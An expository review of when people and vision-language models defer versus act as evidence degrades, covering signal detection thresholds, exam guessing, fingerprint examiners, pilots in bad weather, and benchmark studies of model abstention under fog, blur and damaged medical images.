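Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for any set of payoffs. Suppose that legible and illegible labels are equally common, and that naming a dose from an illegible label costs k times as much as deferring on a legible one. An agent with sensitivity d′ should then have the criterion

c = ln(k)/d′.

Agent D from the earlier table (d′ = 1, c = 0) acted on 69% of legible labels and 31% of illegible ones. With k = 3, its c should be 1.1, and it would then act on only 27% of legible labels and 5% of illegible ones. Agent A (d′ = 2) needs a c of only 0.55, because an agent that distinguishes the two groups well needs less bias toward deferring.

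For D, moving c from 0 to 1.1 reduces the average cost per label from 0.62 to 0.45. Moving c half as far reduces the cost to 0.48, which achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction. Someone learning from experience would therefore notice a large benefit from the first half of the shift and very little from the second.

People tend to adjust too little to odds and rewards. Ackermann and Landy (2015) asked subjects to find a target that could appear in either of two places, and varied how likely each place was and how much a correct answer there would pay. The subjects favoured the likelier or better-paid place, but by less than would have earned them the most money. Psychologists call this conservatism, which here means favouring the more rewarding option too little, not being cautious. Ackermann and Landy attribute it to how people subjectively weight probabilities and rewards. People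 may also stop short of the best adjustment because the last part of it would earn them little more.

Exams test the same behaviour with a real option to defer. An exam might have five choices per question and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −0.25 for a wrong answer. R is then 1.25 and the threshold is 0.20, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right. A student who can rule out one choice has a 25% chance of being right and gains 0.06 points on average by guessing. A calibrated student who wants the highest expected score therefore has almost no reason to leave a blank.

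Many people leave questions blank anyway. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) compared tests with and without a penalty for wrong answers. Everybody answered every question when there was no penalty, as the rule would predict. Some participants skipped questions when there was one, and women skipped significantly more than men. Among participants with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

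Baldiga found no difference between men and women, among 406 participants, in knowledge of the material or in confidence. This suggests that the gap between them comes from a difference in threshold, meaning how confident they had to be before answering. Measured risk preferences explained less than half of the gap, so dislike of risk does not seem to fully account for the higher threshold.

A gender gap also appears when leaving a question blank earns points. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel used about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests. A wrong answer always scored 0, while an omitted answer scored 0 on half of the questions and 1 on the other half. Female participants omitted significantly more questions than male participants when omission earned a point.

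The difference in caution between the sexes varies with the subject and the difficulty of the question. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* examines the Turkish college admissions test, in which students follow different tracks. Women skipped significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track, but the other tracks showed no significant difference. Within the quantitative track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and it reversed in literature. Students' opinions of their own ability explained part of the gap. A person's willingness to guess may therefore vary by subject, and a single number for it could mislead.

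### Fingerprint examiners

Unlike the subjects in these tests, fingerprint examiners routinely decide how much evidence is enough when their answer has real-world consequences. They compare a latent print, a mark someone left unintentionally on an object, with a clearer print from a known person. Latent prints are often small, smudged or distorted, and American examiners have no numerical standard for how much detail they need.

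Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. In 520 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. The other 224 paired similar prints from different fingers, found by searching an FBI database of more than 58 million people. Examiners could defer at two points. They first saw only the latent print and could reject it as having "no value". If they didn't, they saw the second print and chose between identification (the same finger), exclusion (different fingers) and "inconclusive".

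Examiners rejected the latent print as having no value in 23% of all presentations. When they compared prints that they considered good enough for an identification, they made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. False exclusions were much more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of matching pairs. Most examiners (85%) made at least one, although 65% had said that they were not aware of ever having made such an error since their training. A later study of palm prints with 226 examiners found 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% false exclusions, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions*.

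The task itself explains part of the imbalance, since one clear discrepancy can justify an exclusion while an identification requires many matching details. Ulery and colleagues also point to a professional culture that treats false identifications as the more serious error, which is sensible if a false identification can send an innocent person to prison. Examiners therefore require more evidence for an identification than for an exclusion. In this test, 99.8% of identifications and 88.9% of exclusions were correct.

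The examiners' choices give a rough lower limit for R. They answered "inconclusive with corresponding features" in 6.2% of comparisons, meaning they saw similarities but would not commit to a match. Of these pairs, 80.6% did match. If the examiners set their threshold for identification at 1 − 1/R, it was above 0.806, so they treated a false identification as at least five times as bad as an inconclusive answer. The true ratio could be far higher, because the most convincing of these pairs must have been more likely than average to match. The estimate also depends on how many matching pairs the test contained.

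Examiners disagreed much more about whether to reach a conclusion than about which conclusion to reach. Ulery and colleagues counted both "no value" and "inconclusive" as reaching no conclusion. Every examiner made the identification on 10% of the matching pairs, and no examiner reached a conclusion on 38%. Examiners split on the remaining half. In 23.0% of all decisions on matching pairs, an examiner failed to make an identification that at least one other examiner made correctly, but in only 4.8% had most of the others made it. So in a typical disagreement, a minority of examiners made an identification from a print that most of their colleagues considered insufficient.

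Individual examiners also differed widely in how often they reached a conclusion on matching pairs, from 15% to 64% of the time, with a mean of 37% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each examiner saw a different random selection of about 69 matching pairs. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, and real differences between examiners alone would produce one of about 8.

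Two extreme cases show why the number of conclusions is not enough to judge an examiner. One examiner made no false exclusions, but correctly excluded only 5% of the non-matching pairs and identified only 16% of the matching ones. This examiner was too reluctant to be of much use to a court, as Ulery and colleagues remark of examiners who are frequently inconclusive. The other was too ready to exclude, and wrongly excluded 34% of the matching pairs as well as correctly excluding every non-matching one.

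Both ability and leaning seem to contribute to such differences. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones without a significant difference in accuracy, which suggests better sensitivity. But examiners who correctly excluded more non-matching pairs also tended to wrongly exclude more matching ones, as we would expect if they differed in criterion.

### The same examiner, seven months later

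Two examiners may disagree about a print because they have different thresholds, or because neither applies a threshold consistently. To distinguish these explanations, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months. Each examiner rejudged 25 pairs from the first test without knowing that they had seen them before.

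| What the examiner judged | First decision | Number retested | Same decision again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print alone | good enough to identify | 860 | 93% |
| Latent print alone | good enough only to exclude | 250 | 55% |
| Latent print alone | no value | 293 | 85% |
| Matching pair | identification | 265 | 89% |
| Matching pair | no conclusion | 527 | 91% |
| Non-matching pair | exclusion | 470 | 91% |
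| Non-matching pair | no conclusion | 175 | 73% |

(For the matching pairs, the table leaves out those that the examiner had wrongly excluded the first time.)

Examiners were least consistent in the intermediate decision about the latent print, which they repeated 55% of the time. When they changed an identification, they changed it to no conclusion (20 cases) more often than to an exclusion (9 cases). The time between the tests made little difference. When judging whether a latent print was good enough to identify, examiners repeated their earlier decision 92.2% of the time within days and 89.7% after months.

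Examiners mostly changed their minds about the same prints on which they disagreed with each other. For latent prints whose value had drawn any disagreement in the first test, an examiner agreed with their own earlier decision 83.3% of the time and with another examiner 75.2% of the time. Examiners therefore disagreed with themselves about two-thirds as often as with a colleague. Ulery and colleagues conclude that much of the variation comes from forcing a continuous range of print quality into a few categories. This means that each examiner's own deferral curve has a shallow slope, and that examiners' switch points differ less than a single test would suggest.

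Examiners could partly tell which of their decisions they were less likely to repeat. They repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated as obvious, easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult or very difficult. A laboratory could use such ratings to decide which cases need a second examiner. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner who did not know the first decision would catch 81% of false exclusions, while the original examiner looking again months later would catch 70%.

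Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025) made the most direct measurement of the switch point in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*. They showed 56 examiners a small fragment of a latent print next to a full print from the same finger, and asked for a conclusion. They then added a little more of the latent print and asked again, for 13 steps in total. This is a degradation test in reverse, in which the information improves until the examiner is willing to act.

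Two such sequences gave very different results. In the first, the print was so clear that most examiners made an identification after seeing at most three regions. In the second, six examiners never made an identification, even with the whole latent print visible, while one made it from the first fragment onwards. Everyone saw the same images in the same order, so this range cannot be explained by chance differences in which images each examiner received, which inflated the spread in the larger study.

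Aggadi and colleagues acknowledge that both sequences, and the 14 ordinary comparisons in the same study, used only matching prints. An examiner who identifies early may be good at reading prints or may be content with little evidence, and researchers would need non-matching prints to tell which. An examiner's tendency to identify was moderately consistent across the three parts of the test, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.45. Each answer in a sequence may also have influenced the next, since an examiner who has just declared a match may not want to withdraw it.

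Experimenters can't check whether a fingerprint examiner deferred at the right point. They know whether two prints came from the same finger, but not whether a smudged print contained enough detail to justify saying so. Ulery and colleagues use the collective judgment of experts as the best available standard. Forensic scientists still dispute how to treat deferrals. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* describes a proposal by Dror and Langenburg (2019) that "inconclusive" should not be available when a print has enough information for a conclusion, because it would let examiners avoid difficult decisions. The article also objects to judging methods by error rates alone when examiners have more than two possible answers. If inconclusive answers never count as errors, an examiner who always answers "inconclusive" will have a perfect record.

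### Pilots in worsening weather

For a pilot, acting means continuing to the destination, and deferring means diverting or turning back. Under visual flight rules, a pilot navigates mainly by looking outside and must avoid conditions that require flying by instruments. *The Influence of Motivation and Investment on the Length of Time* (Saxton, 2008), a thesis on pilots who fly into degraded weather, gives the American limits. In uncontrolled airspace by day, between 1,200 and 10,000 feet, a pilot needs at least one mile of visibility and must stay 500 feet below, 1,000 feet above and 2,000 feet to the side of any cloud.

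These limits are in effect a legal switch point, defined by distances that the pilot has to estimate while the weather changes. Late decisions can be fatal, and about three in four weather-related accidents in general aviation (mostly private and small commercial flights) kill somebody. Saxton describes a 2004 flight in Hawaii whose pilot set out under visual rules to collect a patient, despite an official weather warning. The aircraft hit a mountainside 21 miles from its destination, killing the pilot and two passengers.

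One explanation for such flights is sunk cost, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. The more time and fuel a pilot has spent, the more wasteful turning back seems. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, found that the chance of a pilot on a visual flight entering instrument conditions rose during the flight and was highest in the last 20% of the distance, which seems to fit this explanation. But this pattern doesn't show what the pilots were thinking. Forecasts also become less reliable as a flight goes on, and being near the destination gives a pilot a good reason to continue as well as a bad one.

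In *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) had pilots fly a simulated cross-country route on which they met the same bad weather either early or later. They recorded how long and how far each pilot flew into the weather before diverting. Pilots who met it early flew longer into it and gave more optimistic estimates of the conditions. If sunk cost were the main cause, the pilots who met it later should have continued for longer.

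Wiegmann and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour at least partly to pilots misjudging how bad the weather was. A pilot with a sunk-cost bias sees the danger correctly but has a lower threshold for continuing. A pilot who misjudges the weather may have a sensible threshold but overestimates the chance of getting through safely. Both switch too late, but the pilots' optimistic weather estimates in this experiment favour misjudgement over sunk-cost bias as the explanation.

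The remedy also depends on the cause. Practice at judging visibility would help a pilot who misreads the weather, but not one who reads it accurately and flies on to get home.

### Stakes, incentives, training and time invested

Saxton ran a simulator study in which some pilots had a financial motive to continue, and varied whether the bad weather came early or late. The motivated pilots continued longer when it came early. Under the sunk-cost theory, they should have continued longer than the others when it came late, after they had invested more. Saxton attributes the result to anchoring, in which earlier information, such as a good start to the flight, has too much influence on later estimates. But the incentive also affected how long pilots continued, so misjudged weather cannot be the whole explanation.

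Time already invested may affect the decision to continue only in some situations. In some simulated flights along a coast with worsening weather, pilots who had already flown farther were more inclined to continue, as sunk cost predicts. Pilots who continued also tended to tolerate more risk. Investment, willingness to take risks and misjudged weather probably all delay the switch, and how much each contributes probably depends on the route and the pilot.

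The effect of experience also varies. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, pilots with more flight experience flew for less time and distance into the bad weather before diverting. Among the fingerprint examiners in the 2011 study, years of experience did not correlate significantly with correct decisions or false exclusions. Perhaps this is because a pilot who flies into cloud quickly learns that the decision was bad, while an examiner who wrongly excludes a suspect may never find out.

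Temperament and working conditions may also influence when examiners are willing to commit. Aggadi and colleagues surveyed examiners about chronic stress and "need for closure", a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Examiners with a greater need for closure made more identifications (a correlation of 0.31), and so did those under more stress (0.27). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between examiners. The researchers did not correct for running several statistical tests, and the result for stress only just reached significance, so it needs repeating. They found no significant link between either measure and decisions about whether a latent print had any value.

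The stakes should influence the threshold, but they can do so in an undesirable way. Aggadi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that examiners are more likely to reach a conclusion when the crime is violent. Higher stakes do not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. In a murder case, a wrong identification is especially harmful to the innocent person, which is a reason to demand more evidence, but missing the murderer is also especially harmful, which is a reason to demand less.

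*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that examiners should not adjust their thresholds to the strength of the rest of the case. Examiners learn about the rest of the case from police and prosecutors, whose information may be incomplete or slanted. An examiner who accepts a weaker fingerprint match because the suspect already looks guilty puts innocent suspects at greater risk, and a court that does not know about the lower threshold will give the match too much weight. If examiners do shift their thresholds, the article recommends that they disclose it.

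According to the same article, little is known about how examiners set their thresholds in real casework. Participants in the fingerprint studies knew they were taking a test. Ulery and colleagues suggest that this may have made some try harder than usual to reach a conclusion and others more or less cautious, so the measured thresholds could be too high or too low.

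## Where vision models switch as images degrade

A severity test measures how a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, responds as the images get worse. Experimenters start with clean images and questions they know the answers to, then damage each image in one way, such as blur, at increasing strength. They ask the same question at each step and record how often the model is right and how confident it is. If the prompt also lets the model abstain, the abstention rates across these steps form a deferral curve. Many published tests don't offer that option, so they show where the model's accuracy drops but not where it switches from answering to deferring.

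### What a severity level means

Image degradation is usually graded on the scale from ImageNet-C, a 2019 set of artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, each with five levels of severity. The levels only rank severity, and level 3 in one software library need not match level 3 in another. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) degrades images in one arm of its experiment and text in the other, and matches the two by level number, not by absolute severity. If a model relies more on the text than on the image at a given level, this may be because the image has lost more information.

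A model's software can also remove much of the blur or noise by shrinking the image before the model processes it. For example, a blur 3 pixels wide in a photograph 3,360 pixels wide is only 0.3 pixels wide after the photograph is shrunk to 336. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested three models that shrink images to 336 or 224 pixels. Blur and noise added to the full-size image hardly changed how much these models relied on it, but the same settings had a clear effect when applied after shrinking. Vankadaru and DuTell recommend stating severity in pixels of the model's input, after any resizing.

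How much usable information an image loses also depends on the question. In *Believing Is Seeing*, removing the colour from the object that the answer depended on shifted the models' preferences, but removing it from an equal area elsewhere had little effect. Some questions need very little of the image. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) shrank everyday photographs to 5 pixels on the long side, and the typical model kept more than half of its above-chance accuracy. A few patches of colour may have been enough, or the models may have guessed the answers from the questions alone.

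### Fog measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, replaced level numbers with a physical unit. They added artificial fog to 1,000 outdoor photographs and measured its thickness by the visibility, V, which is the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera from a distance z is

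t = e^(−3.912 z/V),

and the grey of the fog replaces the rest. (The constant is there because e^(−3.912) is 0.02.) For an object 10 metres away, the share is 53% at a visibility of 62.5 metres and 8% at 15.6 metres. A separate model estimated how far away everything in each photograph was. The fog had eight levels, from 250 metres down to 1.95, each with half the visibility of the one before.

Fauzan and Surya marked one object in each photograph with a red box drawn on top of the fog. The model had to choose the object's name from four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right. They tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-2B, SmolVLM2-2.2B and Gemma-4-E2B.

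They took four readings at each level. The first was the answer itself. The second was internal confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option out of the four. The third was the confidence that the model stated as a number from 0 to 100. For the fourth, they asked again with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and counted how often the model chose it. They also ran a version in which the fifth option was "I don't know". These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B:

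| Visibility | Right | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

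To compare these columns, Fauzan and Surya define a blind-spot width,

W = log₁₀(V_acc / V_aware).

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on clean images to chance. V_aware is the visibility at which a sign of awareness has moved halfway from its value on clean images to the value it should reach, which is 25% for confidence and 100% for abstention. W is positive if the sign of awareness appears in thicker fog than the loss of accuracy does.

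Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy falls to 62%, halfway between 99% and 25%, at a visibility of 12.4 metres, interpolated between 15.6 and 7.8 metres. The rate of "I don't know" reaches 50% after visibility falls by a further third, to about 8.2 metres, so W is log₁₀(12.4/8.2), or 0.18. The "too unclear" option reaches its halfway point slightly before accuracy does, at about 14 metres, which gives a W of −0.06. Internal confidence never falls below 80%, so it doesn't reach its halfway point of about 62%. Its V_aware must therefore be below 1.95 metres, so we know only that W is at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80.

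A W of zero means that the model abstains half of the time when its accuracy is about 62%, which suits an R of roughly 2.6. When errors are more serious than that, the model should start abstaining while it is still mostly right, so W should be well below zero.

### Confidence in thick fog

For all five models, accuracy stayed close to its clean value down to a visibility of about 60 metres, had fallen halfway at 12 to 16 metres, and reached chance by about 4 metres. At 1.95 metres, where the models were only guessing, four of them still had an average internal confidence between 68% and 84% and an average stated confidence between 61% and 100%. Their internal confidence could reach its halfway point only at visibilities at least 6.2 times lower than accuracy did. The internal confidence of the fifth model, SmolVLM2, fell along with its accuracy but was too low throughout. On clean photographs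 it was 70%, while the model was right 85% of the time.

In light fog, internal confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. Qwen3-VL-2B's discrimination score (the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one) was 0.98 at 62.5 metres of visibility and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, but 0.53 at 1.95 metres, where chance would give 0.5. A confidence threshold that works well in light fog can fail in thick fog. At visibilities of 15.6 metres or less, in fog and in an underwater version of the test, three of the models were right on 45% to 50% of the answers they gave with at least 90% internal confidence.

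Rewording the request for a confidence number did not solve the problem. One version told the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear. With that wording, Qwen3-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 96% in the thickest fog, while it was right 22% of the time. Its average confidence was lower with the original wording.

### Naming the reason for abstaining

The same models abstained much more sensibly than their confidence would suggest, as long as the option to abstain included the reason. The table shows the halfway points for the four models whose "too unclear" rates Fauzan and Surya could interpret. The last two columns are interpolated from their results.

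| Model | Accuracy halfway at | W for "too unclear" | "Too unclear" halfway at | Accuracy there if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12.4 m | −0.06 | 14 m | 69% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 14.1 m | −0.11 | 18 m | 72% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 13.3 m | −0.06 | 15 m | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.1 m | −0.21 | 20 m | 80% |

These models rarely abstained on clean photographs, so their halfway points are almost the same as their switch points. The last column is only a rough guide to the models' confidence thresholds, because objects were at different distances from the camera and the models probably abstained more often on the distant ones. If all photographs at one visibility were equally hard, the column would give the thresholds directly, and the models would be behaving as if R were between 3 and 5.

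"I don't know" worked almost as well as the longer option for Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3-VL-4B. InternVL3.5-2B switched to it somewhat later, and only Qwen3-VL-2B switched much later. That delay was even greater in the underwater version, where Qwen3-VL-2B never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the photographs, although its accuracy had fallen to chance. These four models chose the longer option for only 1% to 4% of clean photographs, so a general preference for it doesn't explain the difference. SmolVLM2 did show such a preference, choosing it for 96% of clean photographs. The option's wording can therefore greatly shift a model's criterion for deferring, and no single wording suited all five models.

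Changing the form of the question had an even larger effect. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the object in the box was, for example, a car, the four confident models almost stopped abstaining. At 7.8 metres they chose "too unclear" for 1% to 10% of these yes-or-no questions, compared with 85% to 97% of the questions that offered four names. In the thickest fog they answered "no" to almost every question, with internal confidence above 90%. Qwen3-VL-4B's abstention rate rose to 15% at 15.6 metres, then fell back to zero.

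The models may have answered "no" where they would otherwise have abstained, since a model that sees only grey in the box does not see a car. Fauzan and Surya conclude that this question measures whether the model judges that the object is visible. A user who asks an app whether a smeared label says 200 mg and gets a "no" will think the app read a different dose, when it may have been unable to read the label.

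### How much fog the standard levels contain

Fauzan and Surya also converted ImageNet-C's five fog levels into metres by finding the visibility that kept the same amount of contrast.

| ImageNet-C fog level | Equivalent visibility (median) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110 m |
| 2 | 82 m |
| 3 | 67 m |
| 4 | 65 m |
| 5 | 55 m |

All five standard levels are milder than the fog in which the models failed, and accuracy at every level stayed within 5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Someone testing only these levels would conclude that the models cope well with fog and would find no switch point.

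Levels 3 and 4 use the same amount of haze and differ only in its texture. Within each level, the equivalent visibility varied by a factor of 6 to 8 between photographs, and only 52% of photographs got steadily worse from level 1 to level 5. The conversion to visibility is approximate. The researchers changed their measure of contrast after seeing that the one they had planned to use gave visibilities that did not fall as severity increased.

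The distances in metres also depend on the estimated depths. If the depths were all wrong by a factor of two, every visibility would be too, but W would not change. Gemma-4-E2B was tested on only 600 of the photographs and Qwen3-VL-4B on only 400. No people took the test, so we cannot say whether a switch at 14 to 20 metres would be early or late for a person.

### Medical images beyond the point of reliability

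Hao and Floresca tested whether a model stops answering once it is no longer reliable, using images at 15 levels of damage from clean to black. The model graded photographs of retinas for diabetic eye disease, chose among seven diagnoses for photographs of skin lesions, and answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images. The researchers kept only cases that the model had answered correctly and with little uncertainty on the clean image, because if the model was already guessing, the test could not show when it became unreliable.

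Of the three models tested, only MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model from Google, had enough such cases. Ovis abstained on every clean retina, and LLaVA-Med mostly gave the same letter whatever the image was. The results below therefore come from one small model and 730 cases.

Hao and Floresca set the boundary of reliability at the first level of image degradation where the share of cases that MedGemma still answers both correctly and with little uncertainty falls to or below the score from always giving the same answer. That score was 50% for the radiology questions, because half of them had the answer "yes", 25% for the retinal images, which had four equally common grades, and 18.5% for the skin lesions.

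| Images | Damage | Boundary level | Still answering | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | noise | 4 | 65% | 27% | 38% |
| Retinas | blur | 7 | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| Skin lesions | noise | 3 | 100% | 36% | 64% |
| Skin lesions | blur | 5 | 100% | 35% | 65% |
| Radiology | noise | 8 | 84% | 67% | 17% |
| Radiology | blur | 7 | 87% | 67% | 20% |

Hao and Floresca call every answer at the boundary a "mirage", whether it is right or wrong, but answering there can be better than abstaining. With noisy radiology images, about 80% of MedGemma's answers at the boundary were right, so answering was better on average for any R below 5. With noisy skin-lesion images, only 36% were right, so answering was better on average only for R below 1.6, which is too low to be sensible for a possible melanoma.

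The range from 16% to 100% also depends on how the researchers set the boundary. They had sampled the cases so that common diagnoses did not dominate. When they instead used the most common answer among all eligible cases, the boundary for blurred retinal images moved from level 7 to level 5, and the share still answering rose from 16% to 72%. For skin lesions, the share stayed at 98% or more under every definition they tried.

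Damaging the text of the radiology questions had a similar effect to damaging the images. With random changes to the characters, MedGemma's accuracy fell as low as 44%, but it never abstained on more than about 13% of the questions.

### Right answers to a black image

At the last level, the same black rectangle replaces the image in every case, so MedGemma's answers can come only from the question, the list of options and its learned biases. It answered actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, for all 346 skin lesions, which was correct for the 64 patients who had one. In these 64 cases, the model's accuracy fell as the image got noisier, then appeared to recover when the image was completely black.

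In 37 of 128 radiology cases, MedGemma was right at every noise level, including with a black image, and in 34 of these the right answer was "no". The model did not need the image to get these cases right, although by accuracy alone they would look like the most robust in the test. With a black image, it was right on 63% of the radiology questions. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%, so the wording of the questions probably gave it some clues.

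Other models also keep their answers when the visual evidence is gone. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three models on images from twelve benchmarks, blurred in steps. On many questions, the models gave the same answer at all seven levels of blur, even those where object outlines had disappeared.

Vankadaru and DuTell's experiment suggests that such answers come from a model's learned associations, which it relies on more as the image gets worse. They used images that contradict those associations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. At a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the share of images on which the correct answer was the more probable one by 20 to 48 percentage points. Most photographs fit the associations, so relying on them looks like robustness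 until the model is given an unusual image. An app that reads a blurred medicine label this way would tend to report the most common dose.

Fauzan and Surya gave their models a blank image to check whether the questions could be answered without the photograph. The models scored between 24% and 30% on four-way questions, close to chance, so the questions did require the photograph.

### The order of the options and the model's internal activations

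In the medical test, MedGemma did best on the retinas, where it abstained on all 256 black images when "I don't know" was the last option in the list. It abstained on none of them when Hao and Floresca reversed the list so that this option came first, or when the option was in the middle.

At the original boundary, the share of blurred retinas that MedGemma still answered rose from 16% to 83% when the option to abstain came first, but fell to 9% when it was in the middle. So the model was not just choosing the last letter, nor was it consistently choosing to abstain. The order also affected its answers to clean images. The researchers had selected only cases that the model was right and certain about, but with the list reversed, it was still right and fairly certain on 86% of the retinas and only 40% of the skin lesions.

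A single deferral curve can therefore depend as much on the layout of the question as on how degraded the image is. One remedy is to run the test with the options in several orders and report the spread of the results.

Hao and Floresca also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an image and a question. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether MedGemma would answer or abstain at the boundary. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model responded, and its discrimination score was between 0.90 and 0.99. Activations from the clean image also predicted the later behaviour, with scores from 0.71 to 0.83. For blurred retinas, though, the disease grade predicted it nearly as well as the clean-image activations did.

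This shows that the model's upcoming choice is easy to predict from its internal state. It doesn't show that the model represents whether the image is good enough, because the researchers trained the probe on the model's own choices, which changed with the order of the options. They could not train this probe on the skin lesions, because MedGemma almost never abstained there. A probe that predicted whether an answer would be wrong would be more useful for deciding when to defer.

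### Coarser answers

Multiple-choice tests force a model either to answer or to abstain. In free text, it can also give a less specific answer. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three models from 2023 and 2024 about photographs with five levels of noise, blur or compression. One photograph showed the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto. Claude 3 Opus gave these answers when asked where it was taken:

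| Blur level | Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Togetsukyo Bridge, Kyoto | 90% |
| 1 | Kyoto | 80% |
| 2 | Kyoto | 75% |
| 3 | Kyoto | 70% |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy | 75% |
| 5 | "Lake" | 60% |

From level 1 to level 3, the model kept the part of the answer it could still support and dropped the name of the bridge. A partial answer like this falls between acting and deferring, and can be better than either. Suppose again that the penalty is 4 for a wrong answer and 1 for deferring, and that a correct but vague answer, such as "100 or 200 mg", has a penalty of 0.4 because the user still has to find out the rest. If the exact dose has a 70% chance of being right and the vague one 95%, the average penalty is 1.2 for naming the dose and 0.58 for the vague answer, so the vague answer is best. With more blur, the vague answer's chance of being right might fall to 80%. Its average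 penalty would then be 1.12, so the model should defer.

Claude's last two answers were both wrong. At level 4, it gave a specific but false location with more confidence than it had given the correct city at level 3. Its last answer, "Lake", was vague but still wrong, because the bridge crosses a river. These answers are all for a single photograph, and Borszukovszki and colleagues did not count how often answers became less specific. Measured accuracy at three of the six levels can also depend on whether a grader accepts "Kyoto" as correct.

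In another of their examples, GPT-4V switched late. Asked what was on a sheep, it correctly named an ear tag in the clean photograph and at the first level of noise. At the next two levels it said there was nothing unusual, with 95% and 100% confidence, and at level 4 it described a blue blanket. Only at level 5 did it say the image was too noisy to tell. The three models declined more often when an image was obviously blurred than when it was noisy. They sometimes mistook the noise for a pointillist painting, and a model that misreads damage as part of the scene has no reason to abstain.

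### Admitting or inventing

Newer models still differ widely in whether they admit that something is unreadable. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred single labels in charts from scientific papers and left the rest of each chart sharp. In 228 charts, nobody could have worked out the blurred label from the rest. They then asked the models what the label was, without mentioning the blur or offering an option to abstain.

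| Model | Admitted a problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5% |

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases. In one chart, it answered "Customer Support" where the label had been "Academic Funding". The two percentages for GPT-5.2 add up to more than 100 because a model can admit that a label is unclear and still guess. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described intact charts almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100, so their difference in candour has little to do with how well they read charts.

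How the models were asked also mattered here. When asked to describe the whole chart, GPT-5.2 mentioned the unreadable label in 23% of cases, almost three times as often as under direct questioning. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned it less often when describing the chart (59%) than under direct questioning (71%). Oamen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful pushes them to answer direct questions, but they did not test this, and it would not explain Gemini's result.

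Abstaining whenever something is blurred would also be a mistake. In 215 charts, most of them the same as before, the researchers blurred a part that a reader could work out, for example from the other numbers on an axis. When the models gave specific answers about these parts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. When they guessed at labels that nobody could work out, no model was right more than 14% of the time. To defer well, a model has to distinguish blurred parts that can be worked out from those that can't. The experiment used only one strength of blur, so it cannot show a switch point for any of the eight models.

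### Larger and more recent models

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how much of an object larger models could see. They placed furniture in front of it in computer-generated rooms and measured the share that remained visible. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions about the object's position, distance and size, with "Cannot determine" among the options. The models tended to abstain more as less of the object was visible, but the trend was weak, and some models rarely abstained even when less than 5% of it was visible.

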